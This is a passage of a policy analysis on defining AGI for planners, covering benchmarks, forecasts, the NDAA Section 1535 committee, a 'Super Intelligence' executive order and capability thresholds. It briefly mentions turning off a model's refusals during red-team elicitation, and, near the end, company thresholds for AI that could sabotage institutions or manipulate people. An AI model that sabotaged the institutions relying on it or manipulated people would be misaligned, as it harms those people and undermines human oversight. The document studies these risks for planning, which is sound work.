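The answer under Chollet's definition is probably no, though the evidence is thinner. The best entry in his 2025 competition solved 24 percent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy, according to Aguilera Briones. That result is old for AI, and a current system might do far better. But a high score alone wouldn't show that a system meets the definition, which also depends on how much practice the system needed. The failures on close variants are stronger evidence, because a child who has learned to count mugs on one table can count them on another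 without learning again.

Of the definitions, Legg's Minimal AGI is the one current AI systems most clearly fail to meet. His test gives testers months to search for failures with full access to the system, and Kelly and colleagues found failures at ordinary tasks without that access.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | How much paid work AI could take over | Unproven |
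| Google DeepMind: most cognitive tasks | The share of mental tasks at human level or above | Arguably yes |
| Chollet: efficient learning of new skills | The practice needed to master something unfamiliar | Probably no |
| Legg: Minimal AGI | Whether testers can still find ordinary failures | No |

Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human intelligence tests or skill learning. Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labor. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exercise is an illustration rather than an independent finding, but it produced the same kind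 of split with a weaker generation of models.

### What definitions do to forecasts

In the interview that The Decoder reported, Legg gave Minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a much broader milestone. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent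 record of predicting world events) in 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

The definitions can't account for the whole gap of about two decades, because the forecasters differ too. Legg helped found a company that is trying to build AGI. The institute surveyed a panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before that autumn's advances in mathematics. Different kinds of forecasters also have different track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

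A fairer comparison keeps the forecasters the same and changes only the milestone. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI. Aguilera Briones cites a survey with a far bigger gap, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close unless the experts were allowing decades for employers to switch over. A planner who saw only one of these dates would not know how much the forecast depended on the wording of the milestone.

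Forecasts of something narrower are easier to check. The institute also asked its panel about a METR measure that estimates the longest software task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. It was clear within three weeks that progress was well ahead of the forecast. The panel's AGI question, by contrast, depends on a majority of its members someday agreeing that AGI exists.

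The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines a milestone called the Automated Coder, which AI reaches when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No laboratory test can measure that preference directly, but the company's managers would probably know which they would choose.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, tried to turn the argument over definitions into a measurement. Their framework, "Levels of AGI", rates systems separately on depth (how well they perform) and breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarize the levels of depth:

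- Level 0: no AI
- Level 1, Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person
- Level 2, Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone

To rate a system, an evaluator would choose a set of cognitive tasks, measure how skilled adults perform on each, and see where the system ranks among them. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most of the tasks, so excelling at a few does not help much. The framework rated AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a Virtuoso narrow system and the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI. It treated Competent AGI as the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

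This improved on a yes-or-no answer because two people could now disagree about whether a system was at the 50th or the 90th percentile, as analysts disagree about a missile's range. But the framework set the percentiles and didn't specify the tasks for measuring them. It also had only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five, one of which requires an AI agent to operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents the two schemes side by side as measures of generality.

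### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the tasks. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the prominent AI skeptic Gary Marcus, and Eric Schmidt, though Schmidt has written an op-ed against obsessing over AGI. Under the paper's definition, an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

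Their method comes from intelligence testing. For more than a century, psychologists have studied which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. From those patterns they built a classification of human mental abilities called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, gave each 10 percentage points, and divided the points among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A grader tests the system on each skill and adds up the points it earns. A total of 100 percent means AGI.

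| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

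The individual rows are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, so it could solve a calculus problem but not retain what a user taught it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers hide such gaps with workarounds. A model can process a huge amount of text at once to compensate for having no lasting memory, or search the web to compensate for unreliable recall.

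The total also depends on choices that other researchers could make differently, as the paper acknowledges. Doubling the weight of the two long-term memory abilities would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to about 51 percent. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would lower it to zero, since one of them is zero. Multiplying reflects the reasonable idea that a mind with no lasting memory is crippled however well it does elsewhere, though a total of zero sounds perverse. Under the published method, a system with a zero for memory storage and perfect marks in everything else would score 90 percent, even though Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

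A deeper problem is that the list of abilities is based on people. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always count the mugs on a table, so a short test of a person is good evidence of what else that person can do. AI abilities are too uneven to support the same inference. Human abilities may also not be the right ones to separate in a machine. Brain damage can take away a person's speech and leave mathematics intact, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

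Updating the score also takes a lot of work. *A Definition of AGI* describes kinds of tasks for people to grade by hand, and says that graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, its website still showed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### A successor from Google DeepMind

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a more careful method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote. The paper lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

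An evaluator would first test a system on many tasks for each of the ten faculties, using questions that developers have never seen and that an outside party has checked. A large sample of people would then take the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, while one below the median on any would probably struggle in some.

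The human comparison group has also changed. "Levels of AGI" used adults skilled in the task, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses professionals at the 90th percentile. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education. A machine could beat most of that sample at legal reasoning and still lose to nearly every practicing lawyer, so "human level" means little without a specified comparison group.

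Much of the test does not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say they are working with academics to fill them. They also leave open how to handle tools, though they prefer to evaluate the whole system, including any tools built into it. A history quiz no longer measures a model's memory if the model can search the internet, but banning search makes the result a weaker guide to how the system will perform in use.

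### Would a measurable definition meet a planner's need?

These projects weaken the claim that nobody can define AGI clearly. An agency could adopt the Hendrycks score now, forecast it, track it each quarter and set the total that counts as AGI. Most statutory definitions don't allow that much. A planner would still have to work out how much danger a given score indicates.

Some definitions are easy to check but useless for defense. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, but a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much more serious, but it covers only systems on sale to the public at a limited running cost. It would exclude a secret military model. The cost limit could also exclude systems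 that matter for defense, because a state might pay fifty times the cost of human hackers to shut down an enemy's power grid.

The Hendrycks score has a different limitation. It stops at the level of a highly proficient educated adult, so it can't measure the abilities beyond human level that security planners care a great deal about. GPT-5 had already reached the maximum of ten points in mathematics in 2025, and a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score.

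Suppose one system scores 60 percent because it processes audio poorly and retains nothing from one day to the next, but it finds software flaws better than any human expert. Another scores 95 percent, with good audio processing and memory, but is mediocre at hacking. People defending a computer network should worry more about the first system, even though the second is much closer to AGI. The scores also don't show how either system tends to behave. Burnell and colleagues say that evaluators need to assess such tendencies separately, including how willing a system is to take risks.

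A profile could still give useful hints. A model that cannot store memories will probably struggle to run a secret operation for weeks, so a sudden jump in its memory score would be a good reason to test for autonomous operation again. Burnell and colleagues similarly expect that a system will do badly on long tasks if it cannot plan. They add that their tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual job, and that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

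Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from the dangers a planner might have in mind. They separately define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They say strategically important kinds of AI like these can arrive before or after AGI. A planner who waited for an AGI score of 100 percent could therefore be years late for either. Their paper sets out detailed tests of whether an AI matches an educated adult, but defines each of these two threats in only one sentence.

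## How do laws and official documents define AGI?

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill that would have defined AGI in American law. Congress passed a reworked version that December without the definition. The two texts are a good test of the critics' case because their drafters had to turn the idea of AGI into duties for particular officials.

U.S. Senator Rounds's bill *S. 2604* (2025) defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. It would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon leaders to study AGI and report to Congress.

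The definition is hard to apply mainly because of the word "potential." A model that fails a test of AGI might pass after more training or with better tools, so failing doesn't prove that it lacks the potential. A reader who allows for a lot of further work could count nearly every large language model as AGI, while one who allows for none would count only a finished system. The definition excludes a chess program, but it doesn't distinguish an ordinary chatbot from a machine that could replace a general staff.

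This defect matters less than it seems for a study committee. Its members mainly need to know what they may look into, and a broad definition keeps them from dismissing a system too early. But the same wording would be unworkable in a law that requires action once AGI exists. If a law told the Pentagon to disperse its bombers once a rival had a system with the "potential" to match people, some generals could argue that this had already happened in 2023.

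### What Congress changed

The enacted text is the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Congress kept most of Rounds's structure but reworded nearly every duty.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the committee | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
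| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |
| Policy for future systems | No such duty | Systems more advanced than any existing ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI |
| Forecast | Technologies that would support AGI | Technologies that could enable AGI |
| Rival states | Their progress toward the goal of AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Military effects | AGI | Advanced or general-purpose AI |
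| Adoption strategy | AGI | Advanced or general-purpose AI |
| Threats | Rivals' use of AGI | Rivals' use of advanced AI, including AGI |

The term AGI therefore remains in four duties, but the section doesn't define it. Congress defined only two terms, "innovation ecosystem" and "artificial intelligence". An innovation ecosystem is a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies, and the term matters only for choosing some of the committee's members. Congress took the definition of artificial intelligence from the defense act for fiscal 2019. That definition lists several kinds of system, such as those that learn from experience and those designed to think or act like a human, but it doesn't help in deciding whether a system is AGI.

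The revision also shifted funding plans and measurable goals away from AGI. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, with measurable goals and a list of the resources required, including new financing methods such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. The enacted strategy instead covers "advanced or general purpose" AI, and its measurable goals will guide budgets. No spending depends on whether a system counts as AGI, and no official has to act when one does. Congress did not explain these changes in the section. The drafters may have wanted a broader committee, or they may have been unable to agree on a definition.

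DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* still used the term in its headline, although Congress had dropped AGI from the committee's name in the compromise text the article described. That text didn't define AGI, so the article quoted IBM's definition, under which AI can match or exceed people "across any task." This is a much stricter standard than the one in Rounds's bill, which asked only for "most cognitive tasks."

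### Which duties need a definition?

The committee has to write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. It can do this without defining AGI, because the standard compares new systems with existing ones. For example, the policy could require fresh safety tests for any model that beats the best current one on an agreed set of tasks. The committee would still have to choose the tasks, since a new model can be better at writing code but no better at reading a picture. The clause about systems that "approach or achieve" AGI adds little, because nobody can tell how close a system is to AGI without first defining it.

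The forecast is harder. Congress listed technologies to follow, including frontier models, "world models" that predict how an environment will change, software agents, and neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates nerve cells. Analysts can track every item on that list by counting chips, estimating electricity and testing models. But the forecast is supposed to cover the trajectory of technologies that "could enable" AGI, and opinions about that depend on what AGI is. Someone who thinks AGI means learning a new skill from a few examples might take neuromorphic chips seriously, while someone who thinks it means doing most paid work might care more about the supply of electricity. Any date in the forecast would also depend on the wording, as the surveys of experts showed.

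Analyzing the threat from rivals' use of AI usually requires no definition of AGI. The Pentagon has to defend its networks against an AI system that finds software flaws, whether or not the system can also do unrelated tasks. On this point, the enacted text is better than Rounds's proposal, which asked for "counter-artificial general intelligence strategies" and would have required officials to define AGI before they could start. Congress asked for "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" instead.

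The remaining duty, to assess rivals, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI, does need a definition. An analyst can describe how the Chinese army uses AI without one, but has to know what counts as pursuing AGI to report that China is doing so. If training ever larger general-purpose models counts, every major Chinese AI company qualifies, but if only a declared state program to match human intelligence counts, the answer could be no. The Pentagon could defend either answer to Congress, and the choice would matter because the case for an American race to AGI rests largely on the belief that China is racing too.

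### What has the committee done?

The law required the Secretary of Defense to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reports that as of June 30 no public material showed that he had done so or that the committee had met. It notes that the Pentagon had no duty to announce either step, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove inaction. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon for a staff briefing within 60 days on its plans.

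The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. The Deputy Secretary of Defense must publish the unclassified part but may add a classified annex, where an assessment of China would probably go. Congress required only one meeting every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee might meet just three or four times before the report is due. Congress also gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Basumallik and colleagues worry that such busy people will hand the work to subordinates, who may write something that satisfies Congress but puts off the harder disagreements. The committee could easily put off deciding what AGI means.

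The committee expires at the end of 2027, eleven months after its report. It has no deliverables due in that time, though the members could use those months to revise their policies and spread them through the department.

By July 2026, the House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense act covered autonomous weapons, adversaries' AI capabilities, the reporting of AI incidents within the Pentagon, the large-scale use of AI agents, and competition among AI suppliers. An official can work on all of these without a theory of general intelligence, whereas the proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative would have required one.

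### The Chinese word for AGI

Officials who must assess a rival's pursuit of AGI face a translation problem. The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or in common use. Translators can therefore render the full phrase as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and each is correct in some contexts.

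In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". These mean very different things in English, since general-purpose AI has been on sale for years. Under the first translation, China's leaders had endorsed the goal of matching the human mind. Under the second, they wanted Chinese industry to have something like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

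The surrounding text often helps show which meaning is intended. A month later the Beijing city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covering computing power, training data, large models, and uses in fields such as medicine, finance and city administration. This reads much more like support for general-purpose AI than a plan to build a mind. Chinese writers who mean AGI in the stronger sense also often add the English letters in brackets. But neither clue is decisive, because a government that hoped to reach AGI would also start by buying chips and collecting data.

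DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, names AGI in English as its goal, so the ambiguity doesn't mean that Chinese interest in AGI is a mistranslation. Congress did not say whether a private company's ambition counts as an adversary's pursuit of AGI.

Section 1535 makes the problem worse because it uses both English terms. The committee must study rivals' pursuit of "artificial general intelligence" and the effects of putting "general purpose artificial intelligence" into American networks. An analyst who translates the Chinese phrase as the first term has found evidence that a rival is pursuing AGI, while one who translates it as the second has found that China is doing roughly what the Pentagon is doing. Even specialists conflate the two terms in English. In their summary of the section, Basumallik and colleagues list the effects of integrating "advanced AI or AGI", where Congress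 wrote "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters in a summary for American readers, but it could matter a great deal in an intelligence estimate.

A careful analyst could avoid most of this by leaving the phrase untranslated and describing what the Chinese program funds and how it judges success. The analyst would then be reporting on computing power and specific abilities, as the critics recommend.

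### The Super Intelligence order

The White House has since created a similar ambiguity in its own language with *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026.

The order takes its broad definition of SI from the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. That definition partly describes how AI systems work, such as by perceiving an environment and building models of it, but it sets no minimum level of ability.

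The order's reasons for the change apply to a much narrower set of systems. In the passage Giella quotes, the order says that "today's frontier systems" do far more than imitate parts of human intelligence. It therefore justifies the name by describing the most capable models, but applies it to every system it covers. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

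Borrowing an existing definition has one strength: lawyers already know the text, and the order avoided creating a new category with unclear boundaries. The order also leaves existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The rule applies to what agencies write from now on in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

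The White House seems to regard the borrowed definition as temporary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the legal definition of AI. The deadline was November 28, and Kratsios does not appear to have published a draft by early December, though he could have submitted one privately. On December 6, Giella still used the old statutory wording to define SI.

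If the new definition stays as broad as it is now, "Super Intelligence" will still cover spam filters. If he narrows it to systems that are super in some meaningful sense, he will have to set a threshold and answer the same questions about which tasks and comparison groups to use that have divided the people trying to measure AGI. A narrower definition would also leave agencies without a word for the rest of AI, unless they went back to the old term.

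Agencies have mostly complied with the order, but Giella found them using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI", sometimes on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, a program to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, and six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does.

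This inconsistency is fairly harmless, since everyone knows that "AI" and "SI" mean the same thing on those pages. A more serious problem is that the new term is easily confused with the older word "superintelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, observed before the signing that Trump was taking over an existing term of art. The two terms differ only by a space and two capital letters, and writers are already dropping them. A summary of the order in Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written for professionals in privacy and AI governance, gives the new term as the single word "superintelligence", and Giella does the same in places.

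Official statements can now be read in two ways. The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, states that America is "in a race for *Super Intelligence*" and intends to win it. Under the order's definition, this refers to AI in general, and the site goes on to discuss building the largest "SI ecosystem" and setting global standards. But a reader using the older meaning would conclude that the United States is racing to build a machine that outthinks everyone. Written Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, so the obvious translation of both "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" is *chaoji zhineng*. A Chinese analyst could quote the website as proof that America is pursuing superintelligence, much as an American analyst could quote the Politburo about China.

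The administration has also created a body with the new name. Carter (2026) reported in October, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would join Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on the force. The name doesn't show whether the force covers every AI system or only the most dangerous ones. Giella, who calls it a task force, reports that it has announced guidance on AI compliance, which suggests a fairly broad scope.

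The order may make the Pentagon committee's report confusing about AGI. The law that created the committee keeps its wording, but the report is a new document, so its writers should replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". They would probably keep "artificial general intelligence", which isn't quite the same phrase. Where Congress described a duty in terms of advanced AI, including AGI, the report would then say advanced Super Intelligence, including AGI. Readers who take Super Intelligence to mean superintelligence would get the ranking of AGI and superintelligence backwards.

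### Listing traits, or naming a judge

A law that bans something needs clearer terms than a law that requires a report, because prosecutors have to prove that a company violated the ban and the company has to be able to tell beforehand what is banned. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar faced this problem with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. Their bill would ban superintelligence and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. Giella reports that Sanders repeated the call for a pause and a ban in early December.

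Drunk-driving laws work in much the same way. The danger is an impaired driver, but impairment is hard to prove, so legislators set a blood-alcohol limit that police can measure. The law also punishes some people who can drive perfectly well above that limit. The precursor list similarly risks covering too much. A November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason* is headlined "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". A supporter of the bill might reply that a ban meant to stop superintelligence before it exists has to start with something that comes earlier. That is a fair reply to the objection that the list applies too early, but each trait still has to be good evidence of the danger, which is a question about AI rather than legal drafting.

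In the same *Reason* article, Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That term would also need a definition, since AI already helps write the code for new AI models. But the dispute would be about how much of the work people still do, which an inspector could investigate.

The White House's June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* relies on a secret benchmark, rather than a written definition, to identify "frontier models". The order creates a voluntary program for developers of these models and has the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop the benchmark. The NSA then uses it to evaluate new models and decides which ones are frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers in the program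 can ask in advance whether a model they are still building is likely to qualify.

Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders can't check whether it measures the right things. But developers also can't easily train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, an advantage Narayanan and Kapoor should appreciate. Most importantly, once the NSA has ruled on a model, everyone in the program knows how the government will treat it, even if experts disagree about whether the model deserves the name.

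### Do laws leave terms open on purpose?

Lawmakers often choose vague words deliberately. In 1890 Congress outlawed contracts "in restraint of trade" without specifying which ones it meant, and federal courts have been interpreting the phrase ever since. A precise list would have reflected the industries of the time, such as railroads and sugar refining. AI changes much faster than those industries did, so a precise test of AGI written by Congress in 2025 might soon have been out of date.

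Basumallik and colleagues accept this reasoning for another part of the same defense act, which covers how the Pentagon assesses AI models. They find it understandable that Congress set no performance thresholds there, because standards in a statute can go out of date quickly and are hard to change. But they criticize that part for leaving key requirements undefined, which could make it hard for Congress to judge whether the Pentagon is making progress.

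Their two points are compatible, because an open term works when someone has the job of defining it. Courts did that for restraint of trade, and the NSA does it for frontier models. Section 1535 gives nobody that job for AGI. Courts are unlikely to take it on, because a dispute over what a Pentagon committee should have studied would rarely reach a judge. Congress didn't ask the committee to define AGI either, though the committee could do so and its leaders are senior enough to get the Pentagon to use the definition.

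The defense of open terms still mostly holds for this law. Three of the four duties can go ahead with AGI as a loose label for unusually capable future systems, and a committee that expires in two years can't do much lasting damage with a loose label. The critics' objection would be much stronger if section 1535 released money or imposed penalties when AGI arrived, but it does neither. The objection does fully apply to the fourth duty, the assessment of rivals, because the finding depends on what counts as AGI.

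The committee could fix that in a paragraph of its January report by defining AGI, stating what would count as evidence of pursuing it, and explaining how it translated the Chinese term. Congress could then use the committee's remaining eleven months to ask whether the evidence met that standard.

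## How does planning by specific capabilities work?

A planner who gives up on AGI as an anchor needs something to replace it. Capability-specific planning starts from a particular harm and works back to the AI ability that would make it more likely. The planner has to answer five questions in order:

1. Who might do what harm?
2. Which task holds them back now?
3. How much help from AI would remove that obstacle?
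4. What test would show that an AI system can give that much help?
5. Who does what once a system passes the test?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a particular response is due. Here, it is the level of help that removes the obstacle. The plan fails if any of the answers is missing. Without a test, a threshold can't trigger a response, and if no agency has to act on the test result, it may be ignored.

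### A worked example

Suppose planners worry that criminals will shut down hospital computers and demand money to restore them. (The details and numbers here are illustrative.)

The criminals are a gang with ordinary computing skills. A foreign intelligence service could do the same damage in wartime, but it already employs expert hackers. AI would therefore help it in other ways, and planners would need a separate chain for it.

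To find out what holds gangs back, planners talk to police investigators and people who defend hospital networks. They learn that gangs have plenty of targets and reliable ways to collect ransoms, but very few members who can break into a well-defended network. If the gangs' main difficulty were collecting ransoms instead, a model that was very good at hacking would change little.

The threshold is the point at which a gang with AI but no specialist does about as well as a gang with a specialist. To measure this, testers have teams of ordinary IT workers attack a realistic copy of a hospital network that is cut off from the internet. With the tools of 2023, 10 percent of these teams take control of the network within a week, compared with 50 percent of teams led by a specialist. Planners therefore set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate for ordinary teams using the AI model.

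The testers need many teams, which they assign at random to work with or without the model. With only ten teams in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as five successes against one about one time in seven. The testers also need good elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. They have to give the model suitable tools and turn off its refusals of harmful requests, because a real gang might find a way around those refusals.

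A trial like this is slow and expensive, so testers run a cheaper automated test on every new model and order the full trial when the score jumps. Planners also set an alert level at 30 percent, because the next model might pass 50 percent before anyone runs another trial.

When a model reaches the threshold, its developer limits the hacking functions to vetted network defenders and notifies the national cybersecurity agency. The agency and hospital software suppliers use the model to find and fix flaws before its wider release. The health ministry pays for backup systems and has hospital staff practice working on paper. A year later, testers repeat the trial on a copy of the improved network. If only 10 percent of ordinary teams with AI now succeed, the spending has worked.

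This chain does all five jobs of a planning anchor without requiring anyone to decide whether the model is AGI. The scores of successive models support a forecast, the alert level provides a warning, and the threshold serves as a trigger. The obstacle shows what to fund, and the repeat trial shows whether the funding helped.

### The Pentagon's capabilities-based planning

The Pentagon has long used a similar name for a different method. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a shift from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning. During the Cold War, American planning had focused mainly on the Soviet Union. The department now reasoned that it could not know who would threaten the country decades later, but could anticipate how an enemy might fight. According to a paper from the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, the shift began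 in the early 1990s.

*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 RAND monograph by Paul K. Davis, explains how to plan by specific capabilities. Planners first list many possible wars. Davis's list ranges from a North Korean invasion of South Korea to an attack on drug lords in Latin America. Planners then pick operations that would be important and difficult, such as halting an invasion quickly, and break each into its critical parts.

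For example, an army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometers a day. To stop it within about 100 kilometers, American commanders need working communications and surveillance almost from the first day, unless something else slows the attacker. The Pentagon can therefore measure progress by how long it takes to get a good joint command running after a warning. Because money is limited, planners must also compare how much each option would help across the whole range of possible wars.

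Like the hospital example, this starts with something that could go wrong and ends with something to measure. But Davis was mainly concerned with what US forces should be able to do when nobody knows whom they will fight, while capability-specific planning for AI deals with what a new tool might let other people do. Planners may know the gangs in the hospital example quite well and be uncertain mostly about the tool.

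The Pentagon had trouble defining even the word "capability". A 2005 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it in part as "the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified standards and conditions", which could describe almost anything an army does.

A more serious criticism was that planners could prepare for a collection of enemy capabilities instead of studying an actual enemy. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) called the method "intellectually lazy" for this reason. Davis had dismissed the contrast with threat-based planning as a "red herring". The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) similarly found that the older planning had gone wrong mainly because it relied on single scenarios, and less because it considered threats. Planners can consider many wars and still study the enemy in each. But the criticism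 is a useful warning for AI planning, where planners could easily track test scores and forget to ask who would use a capability and what is stopping them now.

### How AI companies word their thresholds

The best-developed thresholds for AI come from the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all pair dangerous capabilities with safeguards.

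OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible way of causing harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

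| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for a novice in making a known threat | Significant help for people with basic technical training; a separate threshold for novel weapons | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
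| AI R&D automation | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; a higher level covers replacing any Google team that improves AI |

Google's table includes nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological and chemical ones, and it has an exploratory threshold for AI systems that could manipulate people. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the institutions that rely on them.

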